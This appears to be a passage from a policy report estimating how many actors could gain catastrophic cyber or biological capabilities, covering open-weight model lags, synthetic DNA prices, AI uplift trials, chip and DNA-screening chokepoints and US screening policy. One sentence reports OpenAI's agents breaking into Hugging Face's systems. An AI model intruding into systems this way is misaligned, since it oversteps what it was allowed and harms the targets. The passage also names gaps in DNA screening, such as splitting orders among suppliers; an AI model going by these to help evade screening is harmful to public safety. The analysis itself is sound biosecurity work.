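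The lag on cyberattacks matters more for assessing that danger. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need over ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also tested whether models could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from nearly seven months before. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

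| Ability | Source and date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| General | CAISI, July 2026 | 6 months |
| Cyber | AISI, models from early to late 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber | Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The methods differ too much for the last two rows to show that the cyber lag is growing again. Epoch AI thinks its general figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models. AISI probably overestimated the lag slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models.

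All the same, these lags are much shorter than we would expect from training costs alone. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, an actor with a tenth of the leader's budget should be 20 months behind, and one with a thousandth should be five years behind. But both can download a model that somebody else paid for, so they may get the capability within a year. For cyberattacks, the number of capable actors therefore depends less on what each could afford to train than on whether any one of a few companies near the frontier publishes its weights. Bostrom and his co-authors called this situation the unilateralist's curse, and here the new model is the discovery.

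A lag measured in months also doesn't show how much less a follower can do at a particular dangerous task, which is better tested directly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat leading American models in tests of one kind of programming, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models at cyberattacks. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that it scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. In a simulated network attack it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed.

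### What would change the lag

The lag has changed a lot before. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models took over a year to match GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. An open-weight rival appeared four months later, although it did not fully match them.

Leaders can lengthen the lag by raising their spending faster than followers do, keeping their methods secret, designing their own chips, or preventing others from copying their models' outputs. Few firms can make advanced chips, so a shortage would slow followers too. Developers of open-weight models might also withhold the weights of their best models. The Chinese company Alibaba has released the weights of many models, but not those of Qwen3-Max.

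The lag would shrink if performance approached a ceiling, if someone stole a leading model, or if a leader published one. Pilz and colleagues point out that followers may also catch up while leaders put safety ahead of performance. A treaty that stopped only the leaders would have the same effect, and as efficiency improved, more and more actors could pass the level at which the leaders had stopped. The pause would last only if it came to cover the followers as well.

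Faster progress at the frontier can make each month of the lag matter more, even if the lag stays the same length. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports AISI saying that it sees no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities since April 2026 will slow. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, one of them could match the OpenAI models' attack on AISI's hardened network by about the middle of 2027. This projection rests on a short record, and AISI warns that its earlier results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April.

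### Can better models protect against weaker ones?

Many actors could have a dangerous capability without causing a catastrophe if the leaders' models could reliably defeat it. Pilz and colleagues give cybersecurity as the most promising case. A leading model could find a flaw in a program before weaker models can exploit it, and the flaw could be fixed by the time attackers catch up. Even when the leaders' models are no longer much better, the leaders can afford to run many more copies than most attackers can.

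This works only if defenders act on what the models find. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. An attacker could use the fixes to locate the flaws, so defenders need to get fixes to users quickly as well as find flaws early.

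Open-weight models can help defenders as well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* recounts how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't change its defences that fast. Both could be right about different targets. A large technology company can put a new defence in place quickly, but an attacker can choose a victim that hasn't done so.

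Better models help defenders much less if one successful attack is enough to cause the catastrophe, because the defence then has to hold everywhere. They may not help at all where attacking is easier than defending. Pilz and colleagues fear that biology is such a field, because even an excellent model of proteins may not be enough to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

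## Apply the estimate to synthetic DNA

Synthetic DNA is cheap to buy but hard to use, whereas a leading AI model is expensive to create but cheap to use. The price of DNA is therefore a poorer guide to the number of capable actors than the price of a training run.

DNA consists of two matching strands, each a chain of four kinds of chemical unit called bases. Suppliers measure its length in base pairs. A laboratory can copy DNA from a living thing or have it built from a sequence written on a computer, which is called DNA synthesis. The price of synthesis depends on the length.

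| Product | Length | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Short strands | usually up to a few hundred bases | about 5 cents a base in 2014 |
| Gene-length DNA | a few hundred to a few thousand base pairs | from 7 cents a base pair in 2026 |
| Very long genes | 8,000 to 15,000 base pairs | 40 to 45 cents a base pair in 2024–25 |
| Whole genomes | several thousand base pairs for a small virus, millions for a bacterium | by quotation above 15,000 base pairs |

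The price of short strands is an average reported by GenScript, a large supplier, which the biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson quotes in *On DNA and Transistors*. The gene-length price comes from Twist Bioscience's *Gene Synthesis* page, and the terms for longer DNA come from a draft offer by GenScript to Pennsylvania State University. A base pair costs about six times as much in a very long gene as in a short one, so multiplying a genome's length by the advertised rate doesn't give its price.

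### Are genes still getting cheaper?

Carlson has tracked the cost of reading and writing DNA for years, using price surveys and interviews with people in the industry. In his latest update, *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), he reports that the amount of DNA one person can read in a day has recently grown much faster than computing power, and that a single instrument can now read over 30,000 human genomes a year. He found no new instruments for writing DNA and no usable performance figures since 2008, although he thinks companies must have improved the machines they keep for themselves. Suppliers may be able to make short strands in bulk for a tenth of a cent a base or much less, but he had trouble finding out what anyone pays. A rapid fall in the cost of reading DNA therefore doesn't show that genes are rapidly getting cheaper to buy.

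The prices of gene-length DNA look like this:

| Date | Supplier | Price per base pair | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | GenScript | 34 cents, or perhaps 17 | genes in general |
| About 2015–16 | Twist | 10 cents | starting price |
| March 2016 | Gen9 | 3 cents | bulk industrial orders |
| 2020 | Twist | 7 cents | standard price |
| June 2026 | Twist | 7 cents | starting price |
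| August 2026 | Quintara | 8 cents | starting price |
| August 2026 | GenScript | 15 cents | starting price |
| August 2026 | Bio Basic | 15 cents | sale price |

Carlson considers the 34 cents much too high. He suspects that GenScript counted both strands, which would make the comparable price 17 cents. GenScript's price has since fallen by nearly 7 per cent a year if 34 cents is right, but by only 1 per cent a year if 17 cents is. Even that may overstate the fall, because the 15 cents is a starting price for easy sequences. Around 2016, Carlson himself estimated a fall of about 5 per cent a year.

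Gen9's price of 3 cents per base pair is a bad baseline because few customers could ever have bought at it. Gen9 (2016) announced it on 21 March for customers who needed millions of base pairs. A few months earlier, MIT News had quoted one of the company's founders claiming about 2 cents, when conventional methods cost about 20. But Carlson knew of nobody outside universities who was paying as little as 7 cents. Comparing Gen9's offer with today's starting prices would make it look as if genes have more than doubled in price.

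Twist's prices give the cleanest comparison because the company has sold much the same product throughout. IEEE Spectrum's *DNA Manufacturing Enters the Age of Mass Production* reported a starting price of 10 cents a base pair and the chief executive's aim of reaching 2 cents. The company's 2020 prospectus, *Synthetic biology products*, lists 7 cents for basic genes and 9 cents for clonal genes, which come already copied and checked. Twist was still advertising 7 cents in July 2025, and both prices were unchanged in June 2026. But customers now get more for their money. In 2020 a basic gene could be up to 1,800 base pairs long, took six to nine working days and had about one error in 3,000 base pairs. Twist now promises delivery in two to four days with one error in 7,500 base pairs. It also sells genes of up to 5,000 base pairs, though the longest cost 9 cents a base pair.

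Other suppliers' prices don't change the result much. BioBricks' *Gene synthesis price, compared on published per-base rates* found a median starting price of 11 cents among four of them in August 2026, and Life Science Biotechnology's *Gene Fragments* page lists genes at 18 to 20 cents. Elegen may be an exception. BriefGlance's *Elegen Slashes DNA Synthesis Costs, Igniting a Biotech Arms Race* reports that it has cut the price of clonal DNA to 7 cents, which is 2 cents below Twist's price, but this is a single news item and may describe an opening offer.

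Carlson attributes the slow decline to the small size of the market. Customers spent only about $137 million on synthetic genes in 2014. Every new phone needs its own transistors, so chipmakers sell more of them as they get cheaper. But a company that makes a drug in yeast needs only one correct copy of the gene, because the yeast then copies it. DNA also differs from fissile material in this way, since a laboratory that has bought a gene never has to buy it again.

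### What the price does to the count

A gene of 1,000 base pairs costs about $70 at the lowest starting price and would have cost $340 at GenScript's 2014 rate. Hundreds of millions of people could pay either price. If *a* is 1, a fall from 34 cents to 15 cents per base pair should multiply the number of buyers by 2.3, but nearly all of the new buyers could already have paid the old price. As with governments and centrifuges, money stopped determining who could get gene-length DNA some time ago.

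DNA is also a small part of the cost of a biological project. As an invented example, suppose an ordinary research project costs $200,000, including $5,000 for DNA and $150,000 for skilled people. Halving the price of DNA would cut the total by just over 1 per cent, and the number of groups able to afford the project would hardly change. Halving the skilled time would cut the total to $125,000 and, if *a* is 1, raise the number of groups by 60 per cent. An assessor should therefore watch the price per base pair less closely than anything that saves skilled time.

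Even the DNA costs more than the advertised rate. BioBricks notes that difficult sequences, preparation and fast delivery add to the price, often by more than the difference between suppliers' rates.

Scientists had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA by 2002, and horsepox, a much larger virus, by 2018. These scientists were experienced virologists, so their work shows that the price of DNA no longer stopped experts, but it is very little evidence of what people with less experience could do.

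### Making DNA at the bench

Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make its own DNA. For *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*, a 2023 report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Carter interviewed more than 30 experts as the newest machines were coming onto the market. At that time nearly all synthetic DNA came from central suppliers, most of which checked their customers and orders. Once a laboratory has bought a benchtop machine, it no longer needs to order DNA from a supplier. The machine may not make DNA any cheaper, and it does not help a buyer who lacks the skill to use the DNA, but it means that fewer people would notice a worrying request.

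That affects a different term in the calculation. The number of people who can afford DNA stays about the same, but a larger share of them may be able to get a particular sequence without a stranger looking at it, and so pass the secrecy filter.

By November 2026 these machines were in ordinary use. An American policy issued that month requires researchers with federal funding to buy new ones from approved suppliers, but it doesn't reach the many already in laboratories, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on one in the journal *Science*. The policy doesn't cover private buyers (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). The machines' importance is hard to judge yet, because the best-known record of progress in DNA synthesis, Carlson's productivity curve, has had no new instrument added since 2008 and so leaves them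 out.

### Can AI supply the missing skill?

If skill is what limits the number of capable actors, AI could raise that number far more than cheap DNA has. Researchers call the extra ability that AI gives a person *uplift*, and it is large on computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a study of eight sets of biological tasks in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, leading virologists averaged 22 per cent and novices with AI scored 28, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models score 55 to 61 per cent with no human involved, so the person asking the questions seems to be part of what limits the score.

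Laboratory work has produced different results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. For eight weeks, participants worked without instruction in an equipped laboratory on separate tasks that together served as a proxy for making a virus from a known sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

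| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| The trial team's assumption beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

This is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval includes effects ranging from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it was without AI to multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Active Site, which ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

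The smaller measures suggest a modest benefit from AI. Of the three core tasks, one was growing cells, at which 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others. The AI group also did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what the hands are doing.

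Five beginners completed the core tasks in two months with a search engine and no AI. But the trial made this easier by providing a working laboratory and a stock of materials, simplifying some of the tasks, and not requiring anyone to join the steps into one project or hide what they were doing.

The AI group's poor results may reflect bad advice from the models as well as a lack of practice. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's senior authors, contrasts the weak laboratory result with the performance of one of the models used, OpenAI's o3, which had outscored 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialties. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right DNA for one task. Only 12 of them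 succeeded, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill. But the new paper found that just 29 had gone on to use the right DNA and the right method, so as many as 41 per cent of those with a workable plan succeeded, not the 21 per cent that the earlier count implied. The models had often given wrong advice, and newer ones no longer make several of the same mistakes.

This is a reanalysis of the same trial, and some of the people with bad plans would have failed even with good ones. Still, it attributes part of the shortfall to bad advice rather than lack of practice, and AI is improving advice quickly but practice only slowly. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

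### Who gains most from AI?

Novices may be the wrong people to test. Chan and colleagues expect somebody with a university course in biology to gain more, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. In the 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, the AI developer Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning exercises with AI, against 0.37 with only the internet. Even their best plans were not fully workable. The exercises tested only written plans, so the results are open to the same doubt as those of the virology test.

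States and other well-resourced groups are already highly capable, so AI adds proportionately less to what they can do. Chan and colleagues warn that a small proportional gain may still matter more in absolute terms when the group already has specialists, private data and automated laboratories. AI may therefore add few new states to treaty negotiations but make restraint harder for those already there, because each gives up a better capability by abstaining.

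Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training. Such precautions cover only the models that a developer runs itself. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of specialised biological AI tools which found that 61.5 per cent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. They also note that no published study describes a new human pathogen that was designed by AI and then made and tested.

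### How many people could do it?

Nobody has counted the people who could make a dangerous pathogen. Those who think the number is small point to how many steps the work involves. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI helps a good deal with finding information but much less with the physical work that follows, which requires equipment and years of practice. If a project has seven steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of working, the project has less than a 1 per cent chance of success. She thinks this is why bioweapons have historically come from teams with decades of experience and institutional support. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale, quoted in Hindustan Times, says that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting DNA or RNA into cells and hoping for a virus. According to the article, a researcher also has to work out why a delicate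 experiment failed, which no textbook alone can teach.

On the other side, Chan and colleagues describe an analysis that argues people exaggerate the barrier of tacit knowledge, and that found current models could accurately guide a user through making a known virus from purchased DNA. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about what happens when a malicious but otherwise average person can rent expert help. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes him as fearing that there are many such people and that one of them will eventually act. In the same article, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says more reassuringly that most people don't want to commit terrorism.

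Olvera's multiplication is correct, but it allows only one attempt at each step, and researchers try again when something fails. Suppose that 10,000 people (the numbers here are invented) have the money, premises and time to attempt a seven-step project, and that anyone able to finish it could cause a catastrophe alone. The last column shows the maximum yearly probability of each capable person acting that would keep the total yearly risk at 1 per cent.

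| Chance at each step | Chance of finishing | Capable people | Tolerable chance that each acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, one attempt | 0.8% | 78 | 1 in 7,800 |
| 60%, one attempt | 2.8% | 280 | 1 in 28,000 |
| 50%, up to three attempts | 39% | 3,900 | 1 in 390,000 |

A small improvement at every step more than triples the number of capable people, and two extra attempts multiply it by fifty. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from assumptions about persistence that neither side has stated or measured.

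The trial's results for beginners support the sceptics. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, yet only about 6 per cent finished all three. If the tasks were independent, that corresponds to roughly a 40 per cent chance of finishing each one. At that rate, 16 people in 10,000 would be able to complete seven steps. That figure should not be applied to people with a biology degree, who start with more knowledge, or to a group that can assign each step to someone skilled at it. Laboratory insiders also have access to equipment and their colleagues' trust.

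Automation might eventually help people who lack the manual skill for the work. Chan and colleagues describe an AI-directed robotic system that grew cells about as well as people do, and an AI model whose instructions enabled a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly. For now, such systems mostly help organisations that can buy and maintain them, and there are far fewer of these than people who can afford a gene.

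## Look for a scarce input that few suppliers control

Thousands of actors may be able to pay for a capability but still depend on a chokepoint, an input that only a few companies make. The governments that host those companies can agree on who may buy it without involving the users' governments. Suppose that 5,000 laboratories in 90 countries could use a dangerous technique, but all need a machine made in only three countries. An agreement among the suppliers' governments would need three parties, compared with 90 for an agreement among the users' governments.

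In Barrett's terms, *N* falls from 90 to three. But the suppliers then face the same problem as Olson's cartel, because one that stays out can sell to the buyers that the others refuse. The temptation to stay out depends on what the agreement requires. Refusing one order in a thousand costs a supplier far less than refusing every order from a whole country.

An assessor can put five tests to an input:

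1. **Few suppliers.** Each additional host government adds a party to the agreement and another possible holdout.
2. **No substitute.** Users must not be able to get the same result with something else, even at a higher price.
3. **Slow entry.** A high price or a refusal to sell encourages newcomers, so the control lasts only as long as it takes them to learn the trade.
4. **Visible flows.** Suppliers or inspectors must be able to see who receives the input, and preferably what for.
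5. **Willing host states.** The governments concerned must want the control enough to accept the lost sales.

Enriched uranium met the third test well when making it required a plant the size of K-25, but much less well once a few engineers could build centrifuges.

### Chips

Training a leading AI model takes large numbers of advanced chips. Making those chips depends on three inputs that very few companies supply.

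| Input | What it does | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Advanced fabrication | Turns a company's design into working chips | Mainly TSMC (Taiwan) |
| High-bandwidth memory | Feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |

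Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips but relies on TSMC to make them. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips, but like TSMC they buy their lithography machines from ASML. Few industries depend on a scarce input controlled by so few suppliers.

The second test is harder to pass. The Chinese company SMIC has made fairly advanced chips with older lithography machines by printing a layer in several steps. This method costs more and yields fewer working chips, so a developer who relies on these chips is at a disadvantage in a race. That disadvantage matters less if the danger begins at a fixed level of performance, because a developer with worse chips can reach that level by using more of them.

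New suppliers enter the market very slowly. ASML and its partners worked on extreme ultraviolet light for about two decades before chipmakers used it in mass production, and a rival would have to acquire much tacit knowledge. To be self-sufficient, a country would also have to replace all three inputs. Those efforts tend to succeed or fail together, because a government that can pay for one and recruit the engineers can probably do the same for the others. China is working on all three, so its chance of replacing them all is closer to its chance of replacing the hardest one than to what it would be if the efforts were independent. Independent efforts that each had a 30 per cent chance of success within ten years would have a chance of under 3 per cent of all succeeding.

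Some inputs are easier to track than others. A lithography machine is easy to track because it is as big as a bus, costs well over $100 million and needs regular service from its maker. A chip is harder to track because it fits in the hand and can pass through several resellers. The seller also can't tell from the sale what the buyer will train.

The number of chips a project needs therefore matters. Suppose an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice. On Epoch AI's estimate of its compute, training Grok 4 would have taken about 145,000 of these chips for a hundred days. Training Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as well as GPT-5, would have taken about 1,700 for the same period. An order for 145,000 chips would be hard to hide, but 1,700 could go unnoticed among a cloud company's ordinary purchases.

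The host states are the weakest part of the case. Restricting sales costs their largest companies money, and they don't all see the danger the same way. Most governments also don't recognise Taiwan as a state, so it would have to take part through some arrangement other than an ordinary treaty. American export controls on chips show that a government can use this chokepoint, but the United States imposed them to hold back a rival, which gives that rival a strong reason to look for ways round them.

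### What control of chips leaves out

Companies have already bought millions of advanced chips, which an agreement on new sales wouldn't cover. These chips would become a smaller share of the total as new ones were sold. If the stock doubled every year, the agreement would cover half of all chips after one year and three-quarters after two. If sales slowed, the uncovered share would shrink more slowly. But even a small part of the existing stock is enough for a training run like Kimi K2.5's.

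Controls on high-bandwidth memory would also miss most gaming cards and laptops, which don't use it. Manufacturers sell too many of these devices for any government to track each one. They are poorly suited to training very large models, but they can run small ones, and small models have been catching up with the previous year's best models.

A limit on chips also can't recall published weights or control who has them. It can restrict how many copies of a model someone runs at once, which may matter for an attack that needs thousands of copies. Limiting chips is therefore useful mainly for capabilities that no open-weight model has yet, and an assessor should treat it as a control on training.

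### Screening orders for DNA

Unlike a chip buyer, a customer ordering DNA has to send the supplier the sequence, so the supplier can see what the customer wants before making it.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA can use their control over it to screen orders. Their software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Suppliers also verify customers' identities. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private developers wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s, after the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 had shown the danger.

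For most of the time since then, suppliers have screened voluntarily. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that the firms that screen hold roughly 80 per cent of the world's capacity. Many belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to a common procedure. Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that voluntary screening isn't enough. Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. This is the cartel problem again on a small scale, and it explains why an industry would ask for regulation.

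Screening by suppliers with 80 per cent of capacity is not enough, because a buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't check. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit. More than 80 per cent of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Attackers should not be able to find out easily which suppliers might let an order through. Buying DNA should stay cheap and simple for everybody else.

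Refusing a dangerous order protects very little unless someone acts on the refusal. If 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders, and nine in ten of those catch a dangerous one, then 72 per cent of suppliers would stop it. A buyer who tried five suppliers at random would still have an 81 per cent chance of finding one that filled the order. If suppliers also reported each refusal, and each report gave the police an even chance of stopping the buyer, the buyer's chance of ever succeeding would fall to 44 per cent, however many suppliers there were to try. With reporting and 95 per cent of suppliers screening, it would be about 25 per cent. These figures assume that the buyer picks suppliers at random, and one who knew which supplier didn't check would succeed at the first attempt.

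### The American policy of 5 November 2026

In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) announced rules for suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). The framework tied federal research money to buying from suppliers that followed the rules. The Trump administration set it aside in 2025 and promised a stronger one, which arrived 15 months after the deadline set by the president's executive order. The table is based on NTI's account of the new policy, except for the length of the phase-in, which comes from 王.

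| | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Buyers | Anyone with federal life-sciences funding, including those who receive it through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from approved suppliers |
| Orders | Suppliers screen every order of 50 nucleotides (the units of a strand) or more, using a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified |
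| Customers | Suppliers verify them, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years |
| New benchtop machines | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use on conditions that NIST has verified |
| Penalties | Immediate loss of funding and up to five years without eligibility for more; one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution |
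| Timetable | In stages over 340 days, with full force in October 2027 |

The 2024 framework had suppliers check each stretch of 200 nucleotides, a length due to change in October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The new minimum catches much shorter pieces. The 2024 framework also relied on suppliers to declare that they complied, whereas NIST will now test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that this move from voluntary to verified screening is real progress.

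The policy still leaves large gaps. It works through federal funding, so it doesn't cover private buyers. It says officials should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found nothing in it that would do this. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to screen.

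Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objects that pieces shorter than 50 base pairs go unscreened, and that a customer can split an order among suppliers so that none sees the whole order. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that people can alter DNA in many ways without having it built from scratch. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back older benchtop machines but doesn't require it. If laboratories retired a tenth of their remaining old machines each year, about a third would still be in use after ten years.

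A lack of funding or a change of president could weaken it further. NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and run the tests, all "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that the funding is certain. A later president can also rewrite the policy, as the current one rewrote his predecessor's. ARI, an advocacy group, had warned of this in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) and wanted Congress to put the rules into law, because suppliers will hesitate to pay for screening that the next administration may drop.

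### The bill in the Senate

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, proposed such a law on 29 January 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would cover anyone who sells synthetic DNA or the machines that make it to persons in the United States, whoever pays. The definition doesn't depend on where the seller is, so it would cover a Chinese supplier with American customers but not an American supplier that sold only abroad.

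The Secretary of Commerce would have a year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years. Suppliers would screen orders against an official list of sequences and check their customers. They would also report suspicious orders to a shared system that protects customers' privacy. The system could detect an order divided among several suppliers, which addresses one of Esvelt's objections. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals. A court could order damages of up to $500,000 from an individual and $750,000 from a company. Universities with a good record could get faster review, and harmless products could be exempt from customer checks.

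Support is unusually broad. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 3 June, called for compulsory screening. Its signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Still, Congress had not passed the bill by 12 November. NTI was then urging the sponsors to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and to aim for enactment early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. California is considering its own version, Assembly Bill 1864, though Gammack points out that customers can easily avoid a single state's rules.

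### Other governments

The British government published voluntary guidance on nucleic acid synthesis screening in 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. New Zealand has a parallel effort, according to Hopkins (2026) in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

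China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, by ChinaTalk's count. No national rule requires them to screen, though some sections of China's Biosecurity Law could support one. Two of the largest suppliers with Chinese links, BGI and GenScript, belong to the industry consortium and screen voluntarily. The 34 per cent is a share of companies, and many of the others may be small, but a small supplier can make a dangerous sequence as well as a large one.

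### Will American customers spread screening abroad?

Hopkins suggests that suppliers who must screen to sell to Americans may screen everyone. They would already have the software and staff, and might find one system simpler to run than two. Screening would then spread through trade without a treaty. OSTP similarly thought that other research funders might adopt its 2024 framework.

There is some evidence that American lists can quickly change how companies behave. In June 2026 the US Department of War put the Chinese company WuXi AppTec on a list of Chinese military companies. Customers and suppliers cancelled contracts within weeks, according to National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update*. A court blocked the designation in August because the evidence for it was poor. The case shows how American customers react to official disapproval. It is weaker evidence of whether a DNA supplier would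 change its procedures to keep those customers, because WuXi AppTec does contract research and manufacturing for drug companies.

The United States will struggle to use its market both to exclude a Chinese supplier and to improve that supplier's behaviour, because a company that has lost its American customers for good has nothing to gain from meeting American screening standards. Some American policy is meant to end purchases from Chinese biotechnology companies altogether. BGI is already on the military list, and the BIOSECURE Act of 2025 requires the government to name the biotechnology companies from which federal agencies may not buy. The first list is due by 18 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026).

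Purchasing power also influences the wrong suppliers first. Those that sell to American universities tend to be large and international, and many already screen. The suppliers that worry biosecurity experts are more likely to be small companies with local customers. These companies have no American university sales to lose, so only their own government can make them screen.

For that reason ChinaTalk wants screening on the agenda of the talks on AI between the United States and China. It contrasts screening with arms control, where a state that restrains itself while the other cheats ends up weaker, so each needs proof of what the other is doing. With screening, each government protects its own people even if the other does nothing, and can show good faith by going first. The Chinese government does not want a pandemic to start in China. It also has extensive systems for checking identity,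 and checking customers is the harder half of screening.

This argument seems right about the incentives. Screening costs a state very little, so *c* is small, and a state that screens gains something at once. But the argument doesn't explain why neither government had already done it. Part of the reason is inattention, and part is the lobbying and crowded legislative calendar that delay any small measure without an urgent deadline. A place on the agenda would help with both. The two governments would still have to bring in the other countries with suppliers, but there are far fewer of those than countries with customers, and a Chinese rule would close the largest gap that American customers can't close.

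### How long each chokepoint may last

The two chokepoints are likely to fail in different ways. ASML could keep its monopoly for another decade while chip controls stop working for many capabilities, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips each one needs. If that number falls threefold a year, a run that takes 1,700 H100s today will take about 60 in three years. If it falls sixfold a year, the run will take eight. By then, chips that companies bought long ago would be more than enough. Chip controls should therefore last longest for the capabilities that are newest and need the most compute, and they can delay access to any fixed capability by years at most.

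DNA screening depends on suppliers seeing and recognising what they make. Technical change, rather than falling prices, is making both harder. Monrad and colleagues write that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because genomes can now be assembled from short strands in new ways. They back software that screens shorter pieces and are trying to secure benchtop DNA synthesis machines, although they know of nobody who works on the machines full-time.

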